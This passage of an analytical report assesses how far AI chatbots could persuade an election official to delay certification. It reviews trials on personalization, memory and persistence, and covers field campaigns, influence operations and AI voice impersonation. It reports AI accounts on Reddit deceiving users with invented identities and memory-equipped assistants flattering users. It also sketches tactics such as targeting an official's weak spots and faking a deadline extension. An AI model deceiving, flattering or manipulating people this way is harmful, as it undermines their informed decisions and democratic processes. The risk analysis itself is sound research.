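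Knowing who is easy to persuade helps in choosing whom to address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persuader needs a delay in only one of 20 counties. If the administrators' responses to the same argument varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a profile predicted them with a correlation of only 0.3, picking the most promising administrator would gain about 5.6 points on average over picking one at random (1.87 × 0.3 × 10). People probably differ more in how persuadable they are than in which argument suits them, so personal data may be more dangerous for selecting an official than for tailoring what to say to her.

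The assumption that the differences follow a bell curve is the one most likely to mislead. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a bell curve makes it virtually impossible for an argument to work 40 points better on one person than on average. Real people may have rare weak spots, such as an old grievance or a secret doubt. If one person in a hundred had a weak spot worth 40 points and the AI always found it, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what the UK trials found. The trials don't show that this happened, but an average can't rule it out. Thin demographic data would rarely reveal such a weak spot, though years of private messages might.

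### What a conversation already reveals

The best reason to doubt that richer data would help much is that an AI can respond to the reasons people give, as it did with the conspiracy believers. A file of thousands of pages on the administrator might contain nothing as useful as those reasons.

Once the AI has a person's reasons, it seems to matter little whether they arrived in advance or during the chat. In the UK trials, the simplest method was to give the model the participant's own explanation in advance. This added less than 1 point, presumably because the other models got much of the same information from the first few replies. In an earlier experiment with GPT-5.2, a single message that answered what conspiracy believers had written had most of the effect of a full conversation.

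The argument depends on the person being willing to talk and knowing what would change her mind. Participants in a survey have little to hide about housing policy, but an official who suspects that somebody wants to influence her might tell the AI only that her staff have checked the totals. Her emails could show that she complained two years ago about an update to the scanners' software, and that her superiors blamed her when a report came in late. A persuader with those emails could open with the software update and mention the blame she would face if she certified a faulty count. Argyle and colleagues similarly suggest that some background information that is hard to obtain might change attitudes more than the facts they used.

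A profile could also help a persuader before a conversation starts. It might show which colleague's messages an official answers at once, or which week she is too tired to check anything. These facts affect whether she reads and replies, which the trials of personalization didn't test.

### Assistants with memory

Many people now give this kind of information to an AI themselves. Assistants such as ChatGPT can store facts from conversations and use them later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 28 percent contained personal data as European privacy law defines it. Most were well grounded in what the user had said, so they may be less prone to the errors that weakened messages in the 2024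 experiment.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report one of the few trials of how a chatbot's memory of its users affects them. In the trial, run at Google DeepMind, 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot had no memory of the participants. For the second, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the third, a summary of their answers to a questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits, which took about 26 minutes to complete.

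Participants noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Over the five days, participants in every group came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Repeated contact seems to have built trust, with or without memory. If so, an assistant the administrator uses every day might gain influence over her even if it kept no record of their conversations.

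Personalization made people slightly less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first conversation, by about 0.4 standard deviations in both personalized groups. The chatbot with memory had nothing stored yet, so having too much personal data can't explain the drop in its group. Akbulut and colleagues think its instructions to personalize may be the cause. The gap then narrowed for the questionnaire group.

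Two weaker results point the other way. By the end, participants whose chatbot had memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions than those whose chatbot had none. The number of personal details they disclosed also rose faster from day to day. Akbulut and colleagues treat both results as exploratory and did not correct them for the many comparisons they made, so either could be due to chance. If the second result held up, an assistant with memory would collect more personal information that it could use later.

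People in the memory and no-personalization groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the conversations caused this. Such a change would be worrying for the administrator, because her deputy and the county's lawyer are among her best protections against a misleading argument.

The chatbots in this trial gave advice on setting boundaries and repairing friendships over five days. None was trying to change a belief, so the trial is limited evidence about persuasion. Its small effects don't show that an assistant would fail if it had a year of an official's correspondence and instructions to make her doubt a count. *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* (2026), a planned trial at University College London, will test how chatbot memory affects users' beliefs, but it isn't due to end until September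 2027.

For now, memory seems to make ordinary assistants more agreeable. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model. The study had 38 participants, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026). Giving models this history made four out of five more agreeable when they offered personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. The models also reflected users' political views back to them more, but only when they could infer those views. An assistant that remembers the administrator's confidence in her count would probably agree with her unless told otherwise, and it might also agree with a suspicion about the scanners if she had confided one.

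## Whether the change lasts and alters what people do

An AI that makes the election administrator suspicious of the scanners achieves nothing if she no longer suspects them when she has to sign, or if she signs anyway. The standard trial ends minutes after the conversation, so it can't test either possibility. In a few trials, researchers have asked people the same questions again weeks or months later. In a few others, they have recorded whether people signed a petition or donated money.

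### Calculating persistence

Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains at a later measurement. Each effect is a gap between two randomly assigned groups, so the calculation needs four averages:

persistence = (later dialogue average − later control average) ÷ (first dialogue average − first control average)

Suppose both groups rate a policy at 50 before the conversation. Right afterwards, the dialogue group averages 61 and the control group 52. A month later, they average 57 and 53. The AI's effect has fallen from 9 points to 4, so 44 percent of it remains. Without the control group, the effect would seem to fall from 11 points to 7, with 64 percent remaining, because it would include changes that also occurred without the AI.

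*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used an index of how far people's moral judgments moved in the direction a chatbot argued for. The index nearly doubled, from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but it also rose after a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030. After subtracting the neutral chatbot's figures, the effect at two weeks was about 120 percent of the initial effect. With only about 50 participants, the difference between the two chatbots at two weeks was so uncertain that the true percentage could be close to zero or above 200.

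Larger trials can have the same problem. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used conversations with an AI to make 400 people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. It reports that about 100 percent of the effect remained after 14 days (a persistence of 1.02), with no detectable decay. But the interval around the change over those two weeks extends in each direction by about half the size of the effect, so a loss of nearly half would also fit the data.

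People who don't return for the follow-up can also distort the result. In the invented example, suppose the people who came back had moved by 12 points on the day instead of 9. Dividing their remaining 4 points by everyone's 9 still gives 44 percent, but they have kept only a third of their own change. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this in the 2025 UK trials by calculating both the immediate and later effects from people who answered both times. They did the same in the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers, where 2,782 people returned, about two thirds of those who had discussed a policy. This makes the ratio correct for the people who returned, but it doesn't show what happened to everyone else's opinions.

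In the 2024 conspiracy trial, Costello and colleagues cautiously assumed that everyone missing after two months had gone back to their old belief. About three quarters of the original effect still remained. In the second experiment of *Just the facts*, about 5 percent of people dropped out of the full conversation and 2 percent out of the control group. Counting everyone who dropped out as unmoved reduced the effect only from about 13.1 points to 12.5.

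People's answers can also change when they are asked the same question twice. Participants in the 2024 trial also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories that the AI mostly didn't discuss. Among the theories a person had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the control group. Some of the high first ratings were high partly by chance, so the second ratings tended to be closer to the middle. The difference between the groups was about 6 points, and 5.3 points remained after two months.

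A control group can't remove every effect of repeated questioning. People may remember their last answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Someone who gave 61 after the conversation would say 61 again, someone in the control group would repeat 52, and the gap would persist even if the argument's effect had faded. This is more likely after ten days than after ten months. Participants in the conspiracy trial answered at ten days and again at two months, so answering the first time could have helped preserve their answers the second time.

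### Why conspiracy beliefs stayed changed and policy opinions drifted back

The table compares trials that contacted participants again. It includes *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy.

| Trial | What changed | Follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
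| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | No detectable loss |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Readiness to accept being wrong | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on UK policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | Opinions on UK policy | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same trial, human persuaders | Opinions on UK policy | 5–10 months | 5% |
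| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | A faint trace |

The difference between the conspiracy trial and the UK trials is too large to be due to chance. Average belief in the conspiracy theories changed by 0.03 points, give or take about 2.3, between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up. If those beliefs had rebounded as much as the policy opinions in the UK trials did, they would have risen by about 10 points.

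What people hear afterwards may explain part of the difference. Someone who has learned why a flag seemed to wave on the moon rarely hears a new argument that the landing was faked, and most of the people and newspapers around them support their new view, whereas a person persuaded that the government should build more social housing will keep hearing reasons why it shouldn't. Their values and party also stay the same, which may lead them back towards their earlier opinion once they forget the details of the conversation.

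The kind of belief may also affect how long the change lasts, since people in the conspiracy trial chose their own theory and the UK participants did not choose their issue. Removing a person's main reason for a belief may weaken that belief for a long time, while a new statistic about an issue they seldom think about may be easy to forget. Both explanations are guesses, because nobody has randomly varied these features and then measured persistence.

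Costello and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because people had thought carefully about the evidence, which psychologists have long argued produces more durable change than a quick response to surface cues. The 2026 comparison gives this idea little support. If it were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections than the humans' short, slow ones did. Instead, at least as large a share of the AI's effect remained. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance.

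The policy opinions also didn't fade at a steady rate. If about 40 percent of an effect survived each month, only about 1 percent would be left after five months. The 2026 follow-up found that 14 percent remained after five to ten months (interval about 3 to 26 percent). Different models and participants may explain some of the difference, but a rapid early loss followed by a slow one would fit both results. The remaining effect is also evidence that the original change was real, since few people would give an answer to please a researcher and then repeat it ten months later.

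The first few days matter most for the administrator, but neither UK follow-up measured them. In the two nearest results, the weakened conspiracy beliefs had hardly recovered after ten days, but most of the Democrats' new warmth towards Republicans had gone within a week. A false doubt about her count would be more like the policy opinions in one respect, because she would keep hearing the other side from her staff and her own records would contradict the doubt.

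### Repeated conversations and opposing messages

An AI could keep a fading doubt alive by talking to her again. Simple arithmetic shows why this could matter. If each conversation adds m points, and a share r of the accumulated change survives until the next one, the change just after each conversation eventually levels off at

m ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation moves a person 9 points and 40 percent of the effect survives each month, monthly conversations would build up to 15 points and, assuming a steady rate of decay, weekly ones to about 47. Both totals depend on the twentieth conversation persuading as well as the first, which is hard to believe. The AI would probably use its best arguments early, and a person who had already heard them would have little reason to move again.

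No trial appears to have had an AI argue for the same political position to the same people over several weeks. Participants in the 2026 comparison could have several conversations, but each conversation within a study was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. The five-day Google DeepMind trial of chatbot memory involved repeated contact but had no persuasive aim. In the quiz where Claude became less persuasive over time, each question was on a different subject.

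There is also little evidence about competing messages. In the nearest example, Costello and colleagues corrected people within minutes of an AI promoting a conspiracy theory to them, and nobody argued against the correction. There seems to be no trial in which two AI systems with opposite aims each try to persuade the same person, or in which a colleague replies a few days after the AI.

Such a trial would need to vary who speaks last. If effects fade quickly, a weak argument on the morning of the deadline could outweigh a stronger one from the week before. That would favour the administrator's lawyer, who can see her in person that morning, unless she talked to the AI at home the night before and the lawyer, thinking the matter was settled, didn't speak to her again.

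### From ratings to signatures and donations

A change in a rating can last without affecting what a person does. After the 2024 debunking conversations, participants answered survey questions about what they intended to do. They said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest supporting the theory didn't clearly fall, although few had intended to join one beforehand.

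Statements about voting have the same weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues, in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, found that conversations with an AI shifted voters' preferences. A stated voting preference is closer to a political decision than an opinion on housing is, but a voter can tell a researcher one thing and vote differently.

Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments measured actions directly. The first had 8,000 participants and a control group that chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. The AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition and 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the group behind it when they could switch the money to another charity. People also gave that group an extra 4.9 percent of their own bonus, about 8 pence on average. In a task where they could click up to 100 times to raise money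 for the group, they made only 2.3 more clicks, and this result depended on one of the eight petitions. The four measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an AI's influence on behaviour shrinks quickly as the effort or expense grows.

The second experiment compared eight ways of getting people to sign. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act had an effect of 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones had an effect of 20.6. Letting the model combine all the methods worked best, at 23.7 points. An AI trying to make the administrator miss her deadline might therefore do better to talk her through the practical steps of a delay than to give her 20 more claims about scanners.

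In the second experiment, too, a version's effect on opinions did little to predict its effect on signatures. The correlation across the eight methods was 0.18, which could be due to chance, and in the first experiment there was almost none. But with so few versions, a moderately strong correlation would still be compatible with the data, and the eight methods differed too little in the signatures they produced to reveal much of a pattern. The results also compare versions of the AI, not people. A person whose opinion moved a long way may well have become more likely to sign, even if the version that moved opinions most didn't collect the most signatures. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the AI systems that change opinions most also change behaviour most.

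The last study in the 2026 comparison gives the clearest result with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which explained what individual donations achieve, and others talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Most of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from donors giving more, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher.

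About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The charity still kept the first donations, so an AI that persuades someone to act immediately doesn't need the change to last. Persuading the administrator to withhold her signature would be harder, because she could change her mind and sign on any day before the deadline. Her doubt would have to last through every conversation with her staff until then. By contrast, an official who only had to press a button once could regret it an hour later and be unable to undo it.

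Some changes in behaviour last. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare field experiment in which patients had access to a chatbot only until their doctor's visit ended. Three to six months later, these patients visited doctors about as often as others but still had more diagnostic tests when they went. They may have kept consulting other AI tools, or the chatbot may have changed what they asked their doctors for. The doctors' own practice didn't change in any lasting way, and patients without the chatbot were unaffected.

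### Why an average shift need not change a decision

Decisions usually have a threshold. Suppose an official will delay certification only if she thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the count is seriously wrong. A conversation that raises her estimate by 5 percentage points will lead her to delay if she started at 57%, but she will still certify if she started at 5%. A trial would record the same shift in both cases.

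How many people cross a threshold also depends on how the shift is spread among them. For example, 1,200 officials might each have a threshold of 60, with 1,080 starting at 5, 96 at 40, and 24 at 57. An AI could move them by about 5 points on average in several ways. The table assumes that the people who move a long way are spread evenly across the three groups.

| How the average of 5 points comes about | Officials who reach 60 |
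|---|---|
| Everyone moves 5 points | 24 |
| One in ten moves 50 points and the rest don't move | 12 |
| One in twelve moves 60 points and the rest don't move | 100 |

In the last row, 90 of the 100 started out almost sure that the count was right. An average shift of 5 points therefore can't show whether officials with firm views are safe or in danger. That depends on whether very large shifts happen to people like them.

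Some participants in the conspiracy experiments changed their beliefs by a large amount. In the first experiment of *Just the facts*, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on average, from 80.5 to 69.6. The standard deviation of the ratings rose from 15.6 to 24.6, so some people moved much further than others. Of those who started above the midpoint of 50, 16.5 percent ended below it. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points and 23.1 percent crossed the midpoint, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. In the 2026 comparison, which measured policy opinions, 48 percent of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

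But the midpoint of a rating scale isn't a threshold for action. A person who goes from 55 to 45 on the moon landings has crossed it and has nothing to do differently the next day. A real threshold depends on what the person stands to lose by each kind of mistake. If an official cares only about these losses, she should delay when

chance the count is wrong > D ÷ (D + C)

where D is the loss from delaying a sound count and C is the loss from certifying a faulty one. If she thinks a wrongful delay would be four times as bad, her threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. If she thinks it would be 19 times as bad, because she would lose her post and face prosecution while a court could still correct a faulty count, her threshold is 95 percent.

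A persuader can therefore try to change an official's threshold for delaying as well as her belief about the count. Someone who convinced her that no prosecutor would bring a case, and that signing would tie her name forever to a stolen election, might lower her threshold from 95 to 50 percent without telling her anything about the scanners. An official who already put the chance of a serious error at 55 percent would then delay without changing her opinion of the count, while the administrator who puts that chance at 2 percent would still sign.

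## Field studies and real campaigns

Researchers paid almost everyone in the trials described so far to talk to an AI. Nobody would pay the administrator to do that, and the AI's messages would compete with everything else in her inbox during one of the busiest weeks of her year. There is much less evidence about persuasion under ordinary conditions. The best-known experiment with an AI was conducted on people who did not know they were taking part, and the researchers decided not to publish it.

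### Undisclosed AI on a debating forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, an anonymous team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". The team replied to 1,061 posts without disclosing that an AI had written the replies, and counted the deltas. A short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives the results.

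Software randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The table compares them with ordinary human replies.

| Version | How it worked | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | Used the post and five facts about its author, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier comments | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | Used only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
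| Community style | Learned from past replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | Written by the forum's users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The five facts (gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation) added 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is no evidence that a profile helps. Learning from successful replies seems to have made the AI less persuasive. In the UK trials, imitating successful conversations added almost nothing.

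The draft's main claim is that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. This comparison is much weaker than the one between the three versions, because the team didn't randomly assign posts to a human or an AI. The human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who typed one careless sentence, while the AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and another model chose the best. The team also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, so the AI may have had easier subjects.

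The results may also be biased because the team dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their post, the AI's measured success rate is too high. If the three groups were equal in size and none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would be about 6.6 percent instead of 14.6. That is still more than twice the human rate, although a fair comparison would also have to count deleted posts for the human replies.

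The draft also compares the AI with experienced users, who had each earned at least 30 deltas before the comparison period. Even the generic version had a higher success rate than about 96 percent of them. This comparison is also imperfect, because the experienced users could choose which posts to answer, but it suggests that careless human replies don't explain the whole gap.

A delta is also a fairly small concession. In the draft's example of an ordinary discussion on the forum, someone proposes higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects, then awards a delta to a reply for raising factors they had ignored, without saying that they have given up the proposal. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked to hear the other side, whereas the administrator hasn't asked anyone to argue with her about whether to certify. Most posters also have nothing to lose by admitting that a stranger made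 a good point. A delta rate is a share of replies, so it can't be compared with the average opinion shift of 9.4 points in the UK trials.

The experiment has one advantage over all the paid trials, which is that these people were reading replies in their own time and didn't know anyone was studying them, so they weren't trying to please a researcher. According to the draft, no user raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, but the accounts evidently passed as human well enough to get replies and deltas for four months.

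### Consent and the decision not to publish

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage* reports that they also said they had told the models to avoid deception, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the invented identities.

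Those identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. Someone who changes their mind after hearing from an apparent abuse survivor is responding partly to false testimony. The delta rates therefore reflect both the quality of the AI's arguments and the effect of its lies about itself. The draft doesn't report how often the accounts made such claims or how much the claims affected the results.

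The forum's users had not consented to the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions given to the model that guessed users' personal details. These instructions said that the users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

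The university at first defended publication. In a response that the moderators quoted, it called the risks minimal and the insights important, though the lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer then announced the company was sending formal legal demands to the university and the team. The university said the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

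Because the draft is unpublished, outsiders can't check the results against the data or look for errors like those in the 2024 conspiracy trial. The draft is reasonable evidence that undisclosed AI replies can persuade some unpaid strangers to concede a point in public, and do so more often than the average human reply, though it doesn't reliably show how many times more often. Its claim that the AI is approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk goes far beyond what deltas on a debating forum can support.

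A better version of the experiment would be hard to run. People who know that an AI may contact them will read their messages differently. Secretly testing arguments on an election official before a deadline would be far worse than what happened on Reddit. Researchers could get consent from a group of officials months in advance and then contact them at an unannounced time about an imaginary county, but then there would be no real stakes.

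### Why effects shrink outside trials

Ordinary political messages often work in survey experiments but have little effect in the field. In autumn 2024, a public information campaign targeted about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston, Texas, who seemed likely to distrust election administration. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that about half of them, chosen at random, received videos, texts, television spots and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. Similar messages had produced large effects in survey experiments, but Thad Kousser and colleagues found that the campaign did not raise general confidence in elections or reduce beliefs about how often non-citizens vote illegally. It may have slightly increased trust in voting by mail.

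Such a gap likely arises partly because survey participants have to look at the message, while voters can throw away the postcard. Fading effects, opposing messages and participants' wish to please the researcher probably explain some of it too.

Field experiments can err in the opposite direction if they test too small a dose. One pollster compared them to feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking for changes in their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger dose in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which Simon and Altay cited. They studied an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump in five states, with an average of 754 advertisements per voter. The campaign changed average turnout by −0.06 percentage points (interval, −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those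 who leaned towards Trump. The researchers could not observe whom people voted for, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate.

In a 2018 review, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaigns had an average effect of zero on general election choices across 40 earlier field experiments. They ran nine more experiments and found much the same. Campaigns did change some minds when they contacted people long before an election and researchers measured the result soon afterwards, but those effects faded before election day.

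In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared trials of nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, that encourage people to do something without forcing them. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two government nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

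The government effect is 16 percent of the academic one, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals had mostly printed the trials that found large effects. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Because the gap mainly reflects which results were published, it doesn't show that effects shrink this much outside universities, and it is a poor basis for reducing the 9.4 points in the UK AI trials to 1.5. Selective publication is also less of a concern for the largest AI trials, because they had tens of thousands of participants and would have been publishable even with a small effect.

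Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect can't be used to discount survey results either, since that would imply that no AI could persuade anyone of anything outside a survey. American voters usually know which party they prefer, and both parties contact them at the same time. Most of the contact in the review was also brief, whereas an AI can answer objections for as long as a person is willing to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which professional canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations.

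A single discount would also count some of the same losses twice. A postcard does little partly because many people never read it, and the chain for the administrator already accounts for that under reach and engagement. Multiplying her chances of receiving the messages and replying by a shift already reduced for unread messages would give too small an answer. The estimate of her shift should allow only for the other parts of the gap, which are weaker attention during the conversation and participants' wish to please the researcher. Studies of campaign advertisements and nudges don't show how large these effects are in an AI dialogue.

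### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Kalla and four co-authors, compares chatbots with campaign advertisements on how many people will pay attention to each and how well each persuades those who do. Among people who saw them, a chatbot using a version of Claude 3.5 and real campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive. Allowing for the cost of getting voters to engage, the team estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. This makes chatbots cheaper than Simon and Altay supposed. However, ordinary methods were much easier to scale up, because few voters will start a conversation with a political chatbot.

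On the first question, newer models have persuaded people more than a short video did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked 12,988 Americans about either immigration or the minimum wage. On immigration, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the idea with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

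On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the video's effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from the 2025 study to fit the new sample. The comparison on immigration is therefore more trustworthy. Even there, the chatbots had much more time with participants, who typically read about 600 words over seven exchanges. That takes several times as long as watching the video, and a campaign could show a voter several advertisements in that time.

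Leading with facts may not always be an AI's best strategy. In the same research, Chen and colleagues reused the UK trials' instruction to argue with information and found no overall advantage over simply asking the chatbot to persuade. In a second experiment with newer models, GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points without the instruction and 11.0 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with it. The best way to argue may depend on the model, so we shouldn't assume that the strategy from 2025 is still the strongest when estimating the effect on one official.

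### A million texts in Wisconsin

Campaigns have since started using chatbots on real voters, which gives some idea of how many will engage. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts sent texts supporting candidate Chris Taylor to people it had identified as undecided. The texts introduced a virtual assistant and invited questions. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 percent. Deseret News (2026) reports that the effort took less than three weeks.

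The average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is roughly

effect per person contacted = share who engage × effect on those who engage

If each conversation in Wisconsin had been as persuasive as the chatbots were on immigration, the overall shift would be 0.9 percent of 20.3 points, or about 0.18 points, which is around 2,000 of the 1.1 million people. An advertisement with an effect of 13.5 points would match that if only 1.4 percent of the same people watched it. The figure of 2,000 is probably too high, since some respondents may have already supported Taylor or sent only a few words. The group's figures count responses and don't show how anyone voted.

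Advertisements also have smaller effects in the field than in surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, randomly assigned areas of Florida to see Democratic advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2018. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times and watched them to the end over 100,000 times, but the estimated effects on the Democratic share of the vote were very small. The comparison with the chatbot therefore depends on two survey effects that may both be smaller in real campaigns. Ordinary text messages, sent without a chatbot, raised turnout in the 2018 midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*.

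By October 2026, a growing number of congressional campaigns were trying the same approach. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day. One candidate using them, Ace Parsi of West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI". Some of these chatbots are meant to change voters' minds, but they also record what people care about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns then use the answers to plan later messages. It also quotes people in the political texting business who consider texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

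Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content usually varies far more than its effect on each of them. A chatbot that reached twice as many people could easily be worth more to a campaign than one that argued slightly better. A reasonable guess is that the administrator would have a 0.9 percent chance of answering an unexpected text from a virtual assistant she has never heard of. But a message about a problem in her own county would be harder to ignore, and she may be obliged to answer some of her mail.

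### Influence operations and impersonated officials

Governments have also used AI to try to influence politics abroad. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, summarized the company's account in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian campaign set up a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 articles under their names. The campaign's AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

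Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough that officials publicly denied them. This shows that a false claim can reach officials and take up their time, but a denial is little evidence that it persuaded them. The claims may have had more effect on the public, but OpenAI's account can't measure that effect. In both campaigns, the AI mainly produced material for people to publish. It didn't hold long conversations with chosen officials, so the results provide little evidence of how well such conversations would work. OpenAI can also report only activity it detects on its own service, where an operation that used an openly available model would leave no trace.

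Impersonators have used AI to contact individual officials directly. In May 2025, the FBI warned that since April somebody had been using text messages and AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former senior federal and state officials, or people they knew. In July, the Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had been unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

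These cases are good evidence about the first link in the administrator's chain, getting a message through. If a stranger can get a message to a foreign minister, one can probably reach the person who runs a county's elections. The cases provide much less evidence about engagement, and none that an argument from an AI changed an official's view of a policy or a disputed fact. The State Department suspected that the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. The public record is also incomplete, because victims who never notice an impostor don't report one.

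An impostor might be able to delay certification without making the administrator doubt her count. The impostor could send her a fake message from the state's chief election official extending the deadline. If she believed it, she would see no legal risk in waiting, so her strong reasons to certify on time would no longer keep her from delaying. The deception would work only until she or the county's lawyer checked with the state.

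## Whether panel results carry over to informed officials

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an AI tries to change serving officials' minds in conversation. The most accomplished participants in the AI trials competed with the AI as persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four world champions and 11 continental champions in debating to persuade people from a survey panel. Any estimate for the election administrator therefore has to start from people unlike her. But political scientists and economists have run many experiments on mayors, legislators and civil servants, using statistics, briefings and lobbyists instead of a chatbot. Their results help show which differences between officials and the public affect persuasion.

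### Four comparisons

External validity is how far a result holds beyond the trial that produced it. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide it into four comparisons between the trial and the case somebody wants to predict: their populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts.

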